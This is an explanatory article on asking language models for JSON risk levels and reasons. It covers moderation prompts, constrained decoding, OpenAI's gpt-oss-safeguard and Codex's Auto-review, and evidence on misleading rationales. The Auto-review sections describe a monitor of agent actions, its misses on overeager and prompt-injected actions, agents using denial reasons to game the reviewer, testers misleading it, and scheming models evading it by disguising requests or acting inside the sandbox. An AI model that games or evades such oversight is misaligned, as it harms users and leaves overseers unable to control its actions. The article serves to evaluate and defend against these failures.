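# Asking language models for a risk level and a reason in JSON, and how far to trust the answer

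## What a JSON risk assessment is and how a model produces it

Software that handles text from strangers, or that lets an AI agent act on its own, often needs a quick way to check whether a message or action is dangerous. Developers can use a large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They send the model the message or proposed action and require the answer as a small JSON object, which is a list of named fields between curly brackets. JSON is a plain-text data format that practically every programming language can read. The object contains a risk level from a short ordered list, such as low, medium and high, and a reason stated in a sentence or two. A model used this way is usually called a judge.

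Anthropic's *Content moderation*, a guide for developers using its Claude models to screen user posts, includes a ready-made prompt of this kind. The prompt gives the model the message and a list of twelve unsafe categories, including hate, self-harm and violent crimes. It then defines four risk levels (0 for none, 1 for low, 2 for medium, 3 for high) and provides a template with three fields: `risk_level`, `categories` and `explanation`.

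One of the guide's sample comments begins "Delete this post now or you better hide" and goes on to threaten the reader's family. The developer's code pastes the comment into the prompt and sends everything to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. Anthropic reports that the comment comes back as high risk. An answer in the required shape would look like this:

```
{
  "risk_level": 3,
  "categories": ["Violent Crimes"],
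  "explanation": "The message threatens the reader and their family."
}
```

A parser, here Python's `json.loads`, turns this string of characters into a data structure, and the code reads out the three values. Ordinary program logic then acts on them. Anthropic suggests blocking high-risk messages automatically and flagging users with many medium-risk messages for human review. The model rates a sample comment claiming that 5G phones control people as medium risk, so under that policy the comment would stay up and count towards a review of its author. Anthropic also proposes showing the explanation to users so that they understand why a post was removed.

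The prompt puts the level before the explanation, and researchers disagree about the effect of this order. It requires an explanation only when the level is above 0, which saves output because Anthropic's cost estimate assumes that only 3% of posts get flagged. But if the model rates a real threat 0, anyone investigating the miss will have no explanation to read.

The code also limits the answer to 200 tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Anthropic's cost estimate allows 50 tokens for a flagged message, so the limit is normally high enough. But a long explanation can reach the limit before the closing bracket, and then `json.loads` fails on the whole string, even if the risk level was already complete. The sample code doesn't handle that failure, so a developer has to decide whether to let a message through or hold it when its assessment can't be read.

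The scale is ambiguous because Anthropic tells the model to set the level by its "confidence that the user's message should be moderated", while the labels run from no risk to high risk. Confidence is about how likely it is that a rule applies, but risk, as most people use the word, also includes how bad the outcome would be. The guide's fake gift-card offer is almost certainly a scam, so a model that follows the prompt literally would give it a 3, even though it would do modest harm. The same model would give a 1 to a vague remark that might hint at a planned attack, because the remark is probably nothing, even though the outcome could be terrible. A model that rates by severity would reverse the two ratings.

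The guide gives some sign that severity affects the risk level anyway. The 5G comment fits the listed category "Conspiracy Theories" about as plainly as the threat fits "Violent Crimes", yet it is rated one level lower, and Anthropic explains the threat's high rating by its danger. Two comments prove very little, but a developer who sets a blocking threshold on this scale cannot be sure whether it filters by likelihood or severity. Separate fields for the two would at least make it possible to tell.

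### Generation, one token at a time

A model produces the JSON object in the same way as it produces a poem. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything generated so far, and the software picks one, usually by a random draw. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes this as sampling each token from a distribution conditional on the previous tokens. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

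```
p(x1, ..., xn | prompt) = p(x1 | prompt) × p(x2 | prompt, x1) × ... × p(xn | prompt, x1, ..., xn-1)
```

For the moderation prompt, this means that the model generates the digit 3 in one step, based only on the prompt and the characters `{"risk_level":`. It then generates the explanation conditional on the 3, and no later step revises the digit.

Reasoning models work through the problem in hidden text, outside the JSON object, before they generate the visible answer. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes this as two draws, first of a reasoning trace r given the prompt, then of the visible answer x given both r and the prompt. A judge with hidden reasoning can therefore consider a case at length before it outputs a risk level, even when the level is the first field.

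Developers mostly cannot read the model's raw reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns it, and developers can get at most a summary written by a different model. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy, in which the raw tokens stay hidden and a summary is available on request. The explanation field is separate text that the model writes for the reader after its private reasoning.

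Hidden reasoning also counts toward the token limit. Anthropic's sample code runs on Haiku 4.5, where reasoning is off by default, but the same guide recommends the newer Haiku 5.5 for low cost, and that model has reasoning on by default. A developer who updates the model's name and leaves the limit at 200 tokens may get a response that stops before the JSON begins. Haiku 5.5 reasons more on harder requests, so the fault could easily go unnoticed in a quick test on simple posts and then appear on hard ones. OpenAI says its own models typically use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and it advises newcomers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output together.

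### Three ways to get JSON

The simplest way to get JSON from a model is to ask for it in the prompt, as the moderation guide does, but nothing enforces the request. The model's probabilities make unwanted output unlikely but don't rule it out. The model might add a friendly opening sentence, write "High" where the code needs a 3, or include a code fence, the line of three backticks that sets off code in a chat window. Anthropic's prompt ends by forbidding code fences.

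Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models, including the exact Haiku 4.5 version in Anthropic's code. The models answered questions in three stages, with the required format described in the prompt, and a validation library checked every answer. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed. Code fences were the most common fault. Stripping the fence made only 48.0% of the 681 fenced answers valid, because the others also broke another rule, usually a limit on the length of a field. On one of the two question sets, Haiku 4.5 needed 7.96 attempts on average to get through the three stages, while the larger Opus 4.8 needed 3.04, close to the minimum of three. Verma's formats had length caps, character patterns and checks between fields, which made them much stricter than the moderation prompt's three loose fields, so the failure rate should not be applied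 to that prompt. The warning about repairs still applies, because a developer who only strips fences may find that about half of the fenced answers still fail.

A second way is JSON mode, a setting that some providers offer. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* explains that this mode ensures valid JSON, apart from some edge cases, but does not guarantee which fields appear. An answer such as `{"danger": "severe"}` would pass, but code that reads `risk_level` would fail on it. The developer still has to ask for JSON in the conversation. Otherwise the model may produce blank space until it reaches the token limit, so OpenAI's interface returns an error if the word "JSON" is missing from the request.

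To fix the fields as well, a developer supplies a schema: a description of which fields the object must have and which values each may take. Constrained decoding enforces the schema during generation. At every step, software works out which tokens could legally come next and blocks all others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the mechanism. The model first assigns each token a raw score. The software sets the score of every illegal token to minus infinity, and the usual conversion of scores into probabilities then gives those tokens zero and rescales the rest. If p(v) is the model's own probability for token v at this step, and M is the set of legal tokens, the new probability q(v) is:

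```
q(v) = p(v) / Z   if v is in M
q(v) = 0          otherwise
where Z = the sum of p(u) over every token u in M
```

Suppose a schema allows the labels low, medium and high, each a single token, and the judge has just generated the opening quotation mark for the level. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Next token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| low | 0.05 | 0.10 |
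| medium | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| high | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| critical | 0.40 | 0 |
| all others | 0.10 | 0 |

The legal tokens' probabilities add up to Z = 0.50, so masking doubles each one. The model put 0.60 on "critical" and "high" together, and a person translating that view into the permitted labels would choose "high". But masking spreads the blocked probability in proportion to what the legal tokens already had, regardless of meaning, so "medium" comes out ahead. The gap should be much smaller in practice, because a sensible prompt lists the permitted labels and the model then puts little probability on any other word. Format requirements may also reduce accuracy in other ways, and Lee and colleagues' evidence suggests that the mask accounts for the smaller part of the loss.

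Lee and colleagues point to another limitation, which they call myopia. The mask checks only whether the next token is a valid continuation of the text, not what would have to follow it. When a label spans several tokens, a model that has produced the first one must complete a label that begins with it, even if the remaining tokens are improbable.

Speed was an early obstacle because the set M has to be recomputed at every step over a large vocabulary. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, solved this by turning the permitted format into a finite-state machine, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. In their example, the format is a decimal number. The starting state accepts digits or a decimal point, so the software masks the token "A". If the model then picks ".2", the machine moves to a state that accepts only more digits.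 The software lists the legal tokens for each state in advance, so during generation it only has to look up the current list. JSON with nested objects needs a richer kind of grammar, but the same principle applies.

### What the providers guarantee

Anthropic's *Structured outputs* advertises constrained decoding as always valid and free of parsing errors, but it also lists exceptions. If the model refuses for safety reasons, the refusal takes precedence over the schema. The request still formally succeeds, but the response is marked as a refusal and may contain no usable object. An answer that reaches the token limit may be cut off. Text labels may also be capitalised differently than in the schema, typically in a word that follows a space, so Anthropic advises developers to ignore case when comparing labels.

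Of these, refusal is a particular problem for a risk judge, because the messages most likely to provoke it are presumably the most dangerous ones. The code may then receive no risk level for those messages, and if the developer treats a missing level as harmless, the filter will let them through.

OpenAI's terms are close to Anthropic's. Its 2024 launch announcement, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, promises output that matches the schema unless the model refuses or the response is interrupted. The current guide adds OpenAI's content filter to the possible interruptions. Constrained output can also fail in a way that ordinary output does not. Willison, in *OpenAI structured outputs*, quotes an OpenAI employee who described failures under these modes as "rarer but more catastrophic", because a confused model can keep generating text that the format allows without ever closing the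 JSON object. The customer then has to wait until the response reaches the token limit and pay for all of it.

Providers support slightly different schema rules. Anthropic does not enforce minimum and maximum values during generation, so a schema that declares the risk level as a whole number from 0 to 3 would not stop the model from writing 7. The developer has to list the four values instead. OpenAI supports numerical limits, except on customers' fine-tuned models, but it requires every field to be present, so the moderation guide's optional explanation would have to become a required field that may be empty.

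OpenAI's output follows the order of fields in the schema, whereas Anthropic's puts required fields before optional ones. A developer using Anthropic's models who lists an optional explanation before a required risk level will therefore still get the level first. Anthropic also warns that a field asking for the model's step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

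A feature called "structured outputs" does not always guarantee valid answers. Groq's *Structured Outputs* shows that the hosting company accepts a schema in the request but follows it only on a best-effort basis unless the developer turns on a strict setting, which is off by default. Best-effort mode can still produce invalid answers, and Groq recommends it only for applications that can retry.

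### Valid form and correct content

If all these conditions hold, the developer has an object with the right fields and permitted values. The object would also satisfy the schema if the judge had rated the threat against the family 0 instead of 3, with an empty list of categories. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) likewise limits masking's guarantee to the decoding procedure. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the output ever ends or whether its content is right.

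Constrained decoding can raise a model's accuracy score without improving its judgment, because answers that would have been marked wrong for broken JSON now have valid labels, and some of those labels will be correct. *ClaimDB* (2026), a benchmark in which models check factual claims and choose one of three labels, notes that constrained decoding always yields a valid label and so implies an accuracy floor of 33%. But 33% is the expected score from random guessing, and a biased model can score lower.

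How often a correctly formatted answer contains wrong values depends on the task and the model. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested how accurately models fill in structured records, though not how well they judge danger. Even models that followed the schema more than 97% of the time got between 17% and 31% of the individual values wrong.

Restaurant orders are a closer analogy than they sound. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, had four open models turn 300 customer requests into order objects, each with a status: accepted, needs clarification, or rejected for safety. That field works much like a risk level, since it decides whether the software acts. Li ran every request twice, once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the provider's strict schema mode. These are the results in strict mode, in per cent:

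| Model | Valid object | Correct status | Whole order correct | Unsafe order accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100 | 98.7 | 81.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 78.0 | 30.7 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 69.7 | 36.0 | 8.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 61.0 | 2.0 | 41.7 |

The first column is the same for all four models and doesn't predict the others. Gemma, for example, returned a valid object that accepted an order for satay noodles from a customer who had just declared a peanut allergy. "Whole order correct" is a strict measure, since omitting a default size counts as a failure. The last column counts orders that the model accepted even though they conflicted with an allergy or a diet, or included something not on the menu. These errors are the ones comparable to a missed danger.

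Strict mode helped some of the weaker models. For Llama, it raised valid objects from 68.7% to 100% and cut unsafe acceptances from 13.3% to 8.3%, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. It changed almost nothing for Qwen, which already produced valid objects every time. The percentages are weak evidence about how a frontier model would rate threats, because the requests are synthetic, three of the four models are small, and the strongest accepted no unsafe order in strict mode. But they show that a developer cannot infer the rate of unsafe acceptances from the rate of valid objects.

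Li's remedy is a separate program that checks each order against the menu and the safety rules and blocks anything that fails. This works because the program can look up whether pineapple is an available burger topping. There is no such list for checking whether a comment is menacing, so the developer has to collect cases that people have already rated and count the judge's errors on them. Anthropic recommends tracking precision (the share of flagged messages that deserved it) and recall (the share of deserving messages that the judge flagged).

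## The case for asking for a level and a reason

A developer may want a risk rating in JSON even knowing that a valid object can hold a wrong rating. Suppose a judge replied in ordinary prose that a comment "seems fairly worrying, though it could be a joke". A moderator could use that answer, but a program would need another model to interpret it. If the judge instead chooses a level from a fixed list, a few lines of code can publish low-risk comments, send medium-risk ones to a person and block the rest.

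Fixed levels also let a team track how many comments get each rating. If the share rated high doubles overnight, the team should check whether the users or the judge changed. If moderators find that nearly all the medium cases in their queue are harmless, the team can publish those automatically without changing the prompt. It can first apply the new rule to last month's stored levels to see which comments would have been published. With a judge that answers only yes or no, the threshold is set in the prompt, so the team would have to rewrite the prompt and run the old cases again.

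The stated reason helps whoever has to deal with the decision. A moderator who reads that a comment "threatens the reader's family" can see how the judge interpreted it, and can restore the comment if the words are a film quotation. A user who appeals can respond to a specific accusation. When the judge blocks an AI agent's action, the agent needs the reason to find an acceptable alternative.

OpenAI has put these ideas into practice in a moderation model and in a reviewer for its coding agent.

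### Three output designs for one moderation model

gpt-oss-safeguard is a reasoning model that OpenAI trained to classify text against a policy supplied by the developer. Its weights are open, so a company can run it on its own computers. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, a joint work with ROOST, which makes open-source tools for online safety, recommends putting the required answer format in the policy itself. It offers three designs:

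| Design | Answer for a violating post | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Single digit | `1` | Speed matters more than knowing why |
| Rule category | `{"violation": 1, "policy_category": "H2.f"}` | The team tracks its decisions by rule |
| Full object | The same two fields, plus `rule_ids`, `confidence` and `rationale` | People need to understand or check the decision |

The digit is enough for software that only has to block or allow. But when it is wrong, a moderator has to work out which part of the policy the model misapplied, and the category code narrows that down. A team that stores the codes might discover that most of its successful appeals involve H2.f and that the rule needs redrafting. The code still doesn't show how a particular post breaks the rule.

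In the guide's example of a full object, the rationale is that the post compares a protected class (a group defined by a trait such as race or religion) to animals, and the object cites rules H2.d and H2.f. These citations make the reason much easier to check than one like "this is hateful", because a moderator can open the policy at H2.f and see whether it covers such comparisons.

OpenAI and ROOST also claim that requiring a rationale, as the full object does, makes the model reason more carefully and often catch nuances that simpler formats miss. They are the model's developers, and they report no comparison of accuracy across the three designs. The claim could be true, because the model works through the policy in a separate reasoning channel before it answers, and an instruction to cite rules may lead it to consider more of them there. The rationale itself can't improve the decision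 if the model follows the guide's advice to decide first and justify afterwards. A developer could test the claim by running the same human-labelled posts through all three designs and counting the errors.

The guide suggests connecting the model to Osprey, ROOST's rules engine, for audit. Osprey checks incoming events against rules and triggers actions. It logs which rule called the model, and the category and rationale the model returned. Someone investigating a complaint can then see whether an ordinary rule sent the post to the model by mistake or the model misjudged it. A company that runs gpt-oss-safeguard itself can also read the reasoning channel, which customers of hosted models generally cannot. The short rationale is still useful because a moderator with hundreds of cases won't read a page of reasoning for each.

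The same output helps a team test a policy before adopting it. The guide includes a policy on dangerous stunts that permits news reports about them if the reports don't give enough detail to copy. If a draft of that policy made the model flag an ordinary news report as promotion of a stunt, the team could tell from the cited rule which definition to check. If the model returned only a digit, the team would know that the draft had failed but would have to guess where.

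None of the three designs includes a risk level, since `confidence` records how sure the model is and `violation` is yes or no. The guide's sample spam policy comes closer, grading ordinary messages SP0, unsolicited promotion SP2, aggressive or misleading promotion SP3 and outright fraud SP4. SP0 messages pass, SP2 and SP3 count as violations, and SP4 messages also go to a higher level of review. The main attraction of a fixed scale is that the grade determines what happens next.

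The grades share a problem with Anthropic's moderation prompt. The headings for SP2 and SP3 refer to medium and strong confidence, but SP4 stands for maximum severity, so the scale switches from confidence to severity at the top. Under the policy, the model must also lower the grade by one when a case is unclear. An unclear SP2 would become SP1, which isn't defined. A schema that listed the four permitted grades would keep SP1 out of the answer, but it wouldn't specify what the model should do instead.

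OpenAI and ROOST expect a traditional classifier trained on thousands of examples to do better on its task than gpt-oss-safeguard, and at lower cost. They advise filtering content with small classifiers first and calling gpt-oss-safeguard only for ambiguous cases. So a company with a stable spam policy and years of labelled messages may have little use for a written reason. The case for gpt-oss-safeguard is stronger when policies change often, because the developer can edit the policy and test it the same day without retraining.

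### A judge that approves an agent's actions

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. It works inside a sandbox, a set of technical limits on which files it can change and whether it can reach the internet. It has to ask for approval to go beyond those limits. Until April 2026, users had to answer these requests themselves or give Codex full access.

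Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that frequent approval requests can make people less safe. Some users tire of the prompts and switch to full access, while others approve commands they don't understand. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a sizable minority of users had set a permanent exception for every command beginning with `python`, which covers almost anything a Python program can do. Auto-review, the feature the paper describes, sends the request to a second agent instead of the user.

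Before Auto-review, OpenAI tried an experimental feature in *codex-app-server* (2025) that added a model-written summary and risk assessment to the approval prompt. If the model took longer than five seconds, the user saw the ordinary prompt. A poor assessment could mislead the user, but the user still decided whether to run the action. With Auto-review, the judge's answer determines whether the action runs.

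#### What the reviewer sees

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives a shortened transcript and the exact action Codex proposes. The transcript typically includes the user's messages, Codex's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results. It leaves out Codex's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up on the computer without changing anything, though it rarely does.

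In an example from OpenAI's *Codex CLI (Rust Implementation)*, a user asks Codex to find out why uploads to example.com are failing, and allows it to retry with network access if the request looks correct. Codex attempts an upload and the sandbox blocks it. The reviewer then gets the messages, the failed command and a small JSON object with the planned connection's host, protocol and port.

OpenAI published this example in April 2026 with a fix for a fault in Codex. When the user's messages alone exceeded the space available, Codex had been replacing the whole transcript with a one-line placeholder. The reviewer could still see Codex's request to connect to example.com, but not the user's permission or the command that explained the request. Even an excellent judge would struggle to give the right risk level without that information.

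#### What it returns

The reviewer decides whether the action should run and gives a rationale. OpenAI's *Add Smart Approvals guardian review across core, app-server, and TUI*, a March 2026 change to the Codex code, defines the record that the user's app receives. The record has a `riskScore`, a `riskLevel`, a `rationale` and a `status`, which is `inProgress`, `approved`, `denied` or `aborted`.

OpenAI marked this format as unstable. Vaughan, in *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI*, describes a later version that drops the score and adds `userAuthorization`, with the values unknown, low, medium and high. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* confirms that the app can show a risk level and an assessment of the user's authorization, but it doesn't list the values of the second field, so Vaughan's list is less certain. In that later form, a denial of an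 upload might look like this invented example:

```
{
  "status": "denied",
  "riskLevel": "high",
  "userAuthorization": "low",
  "rationale": "The upload includes a password file the user never mentioned."
}
```

OpenAI gives four risk levels and a rule for each:

| Risk level | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Low or medium | The action can run if the policy allows it |
| High | The action needs sufficient user authorization and must not match a rule that forbids it |
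| Critical | The policy denies the action |

In the first version, OpenAI's *Add guardian approval MVP*, also from March 2026, an action could run only if its `risk_score` was below 80. A single score is awkward when consent matters, because deleting a folder is equally destructive whether the user requested it or Codex chose to do it, but only the second deletion should be blocked. A reviewer could lower the score for the requested deletion, but then the score would no longer measure danger alone. If risk and authorization are assessed separately, a person reading the record can tell which of them decided the case.

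The newer arrangement gives up some of the simplicity that supporters praise. A cut-off of 80 is one number in the code, whereas Auto-review's policy is text that the reviewer interprets. A company that wants a stricter rule has to rewrite that text and hope the reviewer follows it as intended. A developer who copies the design would do well to add a check in code that blocks any action rated critical.

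OpenAI's Codex doesn't run an action if it can't read the reviewer's output or if the reviewer takes too long. But Codex is told that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is dangerous.

#### What happens after a denial

When the reviewer denies an action, OpenAI's software returns the rationale to Codex with instructions not to pursue the same result by a workaround, to continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise to stop and ask the user. In the invented example above, the rationale identifies the password file as the problem, so Codex could leave the file out and request the upload again. A bare "denied" would not show whether the problem was the destination, the file or the use of the network.

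An agent that learns why the reviewer refused a request could also use the reason to make a bad request sound better. Trębacz and colleagues watch for attempts to game the reviewer, and they limit the number of denials partly because of this risk. In the version that OpenAI documents, Codex's current turn ends after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. Any other result resets the count of consecutive denials. If the reviewer alternated between denials and approvals, starting with a denial, the second limit would end the turn at the nineteenth review.

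The user can appeal a denial with the command `/approve`, which lists up to ten recent denials and lets the user select one action for a single retry. The approval covers only that exact action. The retry goes back to the same reviewer with the user's approval, but the reviewer can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. The appeal gives the reviewer new evidence about authorization, but it protects less against a misunderstanding of the policy, because the same model applies the same text again.

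*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's security staff use Codex logs to investigate events afterwards. Ordinary security software may report that a program started or a file changed, without showing what the user had asked for. The Codex logs add the original request, the approval decisions and the result of each tool call. An AI agent examines the logs first and passes its analysis to the security team, which has to distinguish expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from real incidents. OpenAI also uses the logs to see how often the network sandbox blocks actions or asks for approval, and where its settings need adjusting. The company is describing its own practice, and it gives no figures for how often the logs changed an investigation's outcome.

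### How well Auto-review decides

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the saving in human attention with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review assessed the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Users therefore received three requests instead of 720. OpenAI warns that the ratios depend on the type of work and the sandbox settings.

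That is a large practical benefit, but the snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were correct. A separate test on internal traffic from March 2026 found that Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. This shows that the reviewer rarely blocks requests users would allow, but it is weaker evidence of safety because, as OpenAI complains, people approve commands without understanding them. If a user approved a dangerous command, the test counts the reviewer's approval as a success.

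To measure safety, OpenAI mainly used synthetic cases, since truly dangerous actions are rare in its own traffic. It reported recall on three tests:

| Test | What counts as a success | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | Denying an unintended data transfer, a weakening of security or an irreversible operation | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection | Denying remote code execution, theft of secrets or an upload to an outside destination | 99.3% |
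| MonitoringBench [Hard] | Denying any action in a whole sequence | 96.1% |

The first result means that Auto-review let through almost one in ten of the overeager actions. In an overeager action, an agent causes harm while trying to complete its task, without anyone attacking it. In prompt injection, by contrast, someone plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, to turn it against its user.

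The 99.3% recall for prompt injection covers only the three kinds of attack in the table. Recall falls to 90.2%, according to a footnote, when the test includes every category, among them destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review allowed the missed cases mostly because it judged them not serious enough, and that they often agreed with it. If so, some of the misses are errors in the test's labels, and 90.2% understates how well the reviewer stops serious attacks. But they don't say how many of the misses they agreed with, so readers can't calculate a corrected figure.

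The 96.1% can't be compared directly with the other two because a single denial anywhere in a sequence counts as catching it. Suppose each sequence contained three harmful actions and the reviewer's errors were independent. A reviewer that caught 66% of harmful actions would still stop about 96% of the sequences. The true number of harmful actions per sequence may be different, but the example shows how far this measure can exceed the share of harmful actions caught. A sequence would also count as caught if the reviewer denied a harmless step and approved the harmful one.

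All three figures measure only the decision to deny, so they don't show whether the risk level was right. Auto-review gets the same credit for denying an action whether it rated the risk high or critical, even if it picked the wrong one. A company that wanted to count critical actions, or send only those to its security team, would need to test the levels separately.

Some evidence suggests that the rationale helps. OpenAI reports that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials in internal use. But the rationale comes with an instruction to look for something safer, and OpenAI gives no result for denials with the instruction alone, so Codex might have recovered nearly as often without the rationale. Comparing the two would take little work and would show developers whether the rationale helps the agent enough to be worth generating.

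The reviewer in April was GPT-5.4 Thinking with its reasoning set to low. OpenAI found that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and at judging what the user wanted, so a newer reviewer may do better than these figures. OpenAI still cautions against treating Auto-review as a guarantee, because its own testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

OpenAI also says that Auto-review is not a defence against scheming, in which a model hides what it is trying to do. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions. In the snapshot, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions took place inside the sandbox.

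## The case against relying on them

OpenAI could measure Auto-review's mistakes because it built tests for them. A developer who copies the output format but skips the tests has only the JSON objects to judge by, and critics argue that these look more trustworthy than they are. The critics' three arguments concern the risk level, the reason, and the person who reads them.

### A level looks like a measurement

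A `risk_level` of "high" has no unit, so its meaning can vary between models. Suppose one model uses "high" for any message that probably breaks a rule, while another reserves it for threats to life. They will give a crude insult different levels even if they agree about what it means and how much harm it could do. If a company replaces the first model with the second, its count of high-risk messages will fall sharply even though its users are behaving as before.

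People have the same trouble understanding each other. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research showing that readers vary widely in how they interpret the same verbal description of risk, and that expert panels and the public understand probability words differently. It also describes the alarm in 2015 when the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified processed meat as a Group 1 carcinogen. The classification is based on whether something can cause cancer, but many people thought it indicated how much cancer processed meat causes.

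Language models seem to put words for likelihood in roughly the right order but attach the wrong probabilities to them. In *IDEA* (2026), models rated likelihood on a seven-level verbal scale. The paper compared pairs of situations in which one had every factor present in the other and at least one more. In 87.6% of 7,680 pairs, the model rated the situation with more factors at least as likely as the other. This test is lenient because ties count as successes, so a model that always gave the same level would score 100%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that models order probability words much as people do but attach higher probabilities to them, and that asking for an explanation doesn't reliably correct this. Both papers study words for likelihood, so their findings apply to risk levels only by analogy.

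If a model's ratings put messages in the correct order of risk, that is enough to sort a moderator's queue with the worst cases at the top. But a developer can't tell from the order alone which rating should trigger blocking, and the order doesn't justify averaging the ratings. On a scale from 0 to 3, three messages rated 1 have the same average as two harmless messages rated 0 and a death threat rated 3.

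Supporters can answer much of this by defining the levels in the prompt. If "high" means a credible threat of physical harm to an identifiable person, a moderator can compare the definition with the message. Two judges given the same definition should also disagree less, though only measuring their agreement can confirm this. Numerical scores need definitions too, because the `risk_score` of 80 in the first version of Codex's reviewer is no easier to interpret than "high" if nobody has said what 80 means.

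### A model can write a reason for any level

The critics' next argument is about evidence. A fluent reason should raise a reader's confidence in the level only if fluent reasons accompany right levels more often than wrong ones. In the odds form of Bayes' rule:

```
odds that the level is right, after seeing a fluent reason
  = odds before × P(fluent reason | level right) / P(fluent reason | level wrong)
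```

If a model assigns the right risk level nine times in ten, the odds that a given level is right are 9 to 1 before anyone reads the reason. When the schema requires a reason, the model will write a fluent one almost every time, whether the level is right or wrong. A fluent reason is therefore about equally likely in both cases, so finding one leaves the odds close to 9 to 1.

The content of a reason could still help readers spot a wrong level if wrong levels tended to come with visibly worse reasons. *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (Wang, Hee and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, explain why each of 100 tweets was hateful and why it was not. One tweet suggested banning the Nazis before worrying about the author's own tweeting. When the prompt called the tweet hateful, GPT-3 explained that the tweet played down the severity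 of Nazi ideology. When the prompt called it non-hateful, GPT-3 explained that the tweet made no derogatory statement and only proposed a different priority. Three raters gave both explanations 4 out of 5 for fluency, but rated the non-hateful one much more persuasive, at 4.0 against 2.0.

Raters did not reliably find the correct explanation more persuasive than the incorrect one. When GPT-3 received a plain request to explain, they rated the correct explanation 3.60 for persuasiveness and the incorrect one 2.33 for tweets labelled hateful. For tweets labelled non-hateful, they rated the incorrect explanation higher, at 3.37 against 3.03. Wang and colleagues point out that some of the non-hateful tweets contained slurs, which made them hard to defend. A moderation judge is likely to over-flag such messages, and a persuasive reason would then support the error.

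Newer models can also write convincing reasons for wrong answers. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini answer questions about images, 96 of them wrongly and 84 correctly, and write a short justification for each answer. They then asked 14 models, including GPT-5.4 mini itself, to accept or reject the answers. On average, these judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers without the justifications and 29.7% with them. The justifications mostly made the judges more likely to accept any answer, since the share of correct answers they rejected also fell, from 23.3% to 12.6%, and Cai and colleagues found no clear change in their average ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

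The effect varied by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw a justification. The task is also very different from rating a threat. Still, a developer who has a second model check the first one's risk ratings should consider withholding the stated reason until a test shows that showing it helps.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) concludes that a model that gives a plausible rationale should be credited with writing a rationale, but not with explaining its decision. People have a similar weakness. In experiments the paper cites, researchers secretly altered the outcome of people's choices, and the participants then gave convincing reasons for choices they hadn't made. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports similar rationalising by models that judge summaries, though whether a reason is faithful is a separate question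 from whether it is useful to a reader.

### Do written reasons lead people to accept wrong ratings?

If a stated reason is weak evidence for a rating but sounds good, people may accept a wrong rating they would have questioned without it. Testing this requires an experiment that gives people AI advice alone for some decisions and advice with an explanation for others, with some of the advice wrong. Three recent experiments come close to testing this, but none involved risk ratings.

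*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gave 308 American adults hard factual questions with two possible answers, along with a fictional AI's answer to each. Each participant saw some answers with an explanation and some without. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice that was right 75% of the time, and only some groups got explanations. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either without help or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4.

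The table gives percentages without and with an explanation. The radiology row compares GPT-4's standard output to its step-by-step reasoning. In that row, the figures for correct advice come from cases where the explanation was also correct, and the figures for wrong advice come from cases where the explanation was also wrong.

| Study | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
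| Kim and colleagues | 67.2 → 78.2 | 21.8 → 17.2 |
| Mishra and colleagues | 69.9 → 74.6 | 40.0 → 37.7 |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 90.1 → 90.8 | 69.4 → 69.6 |

Explanations didn't help people catch wrong advice in any of the three studies. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. The drop in the car study was small enough to be due to chance, and the radiologists' figures barely changed. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance but adding explanations didn't improve it more.

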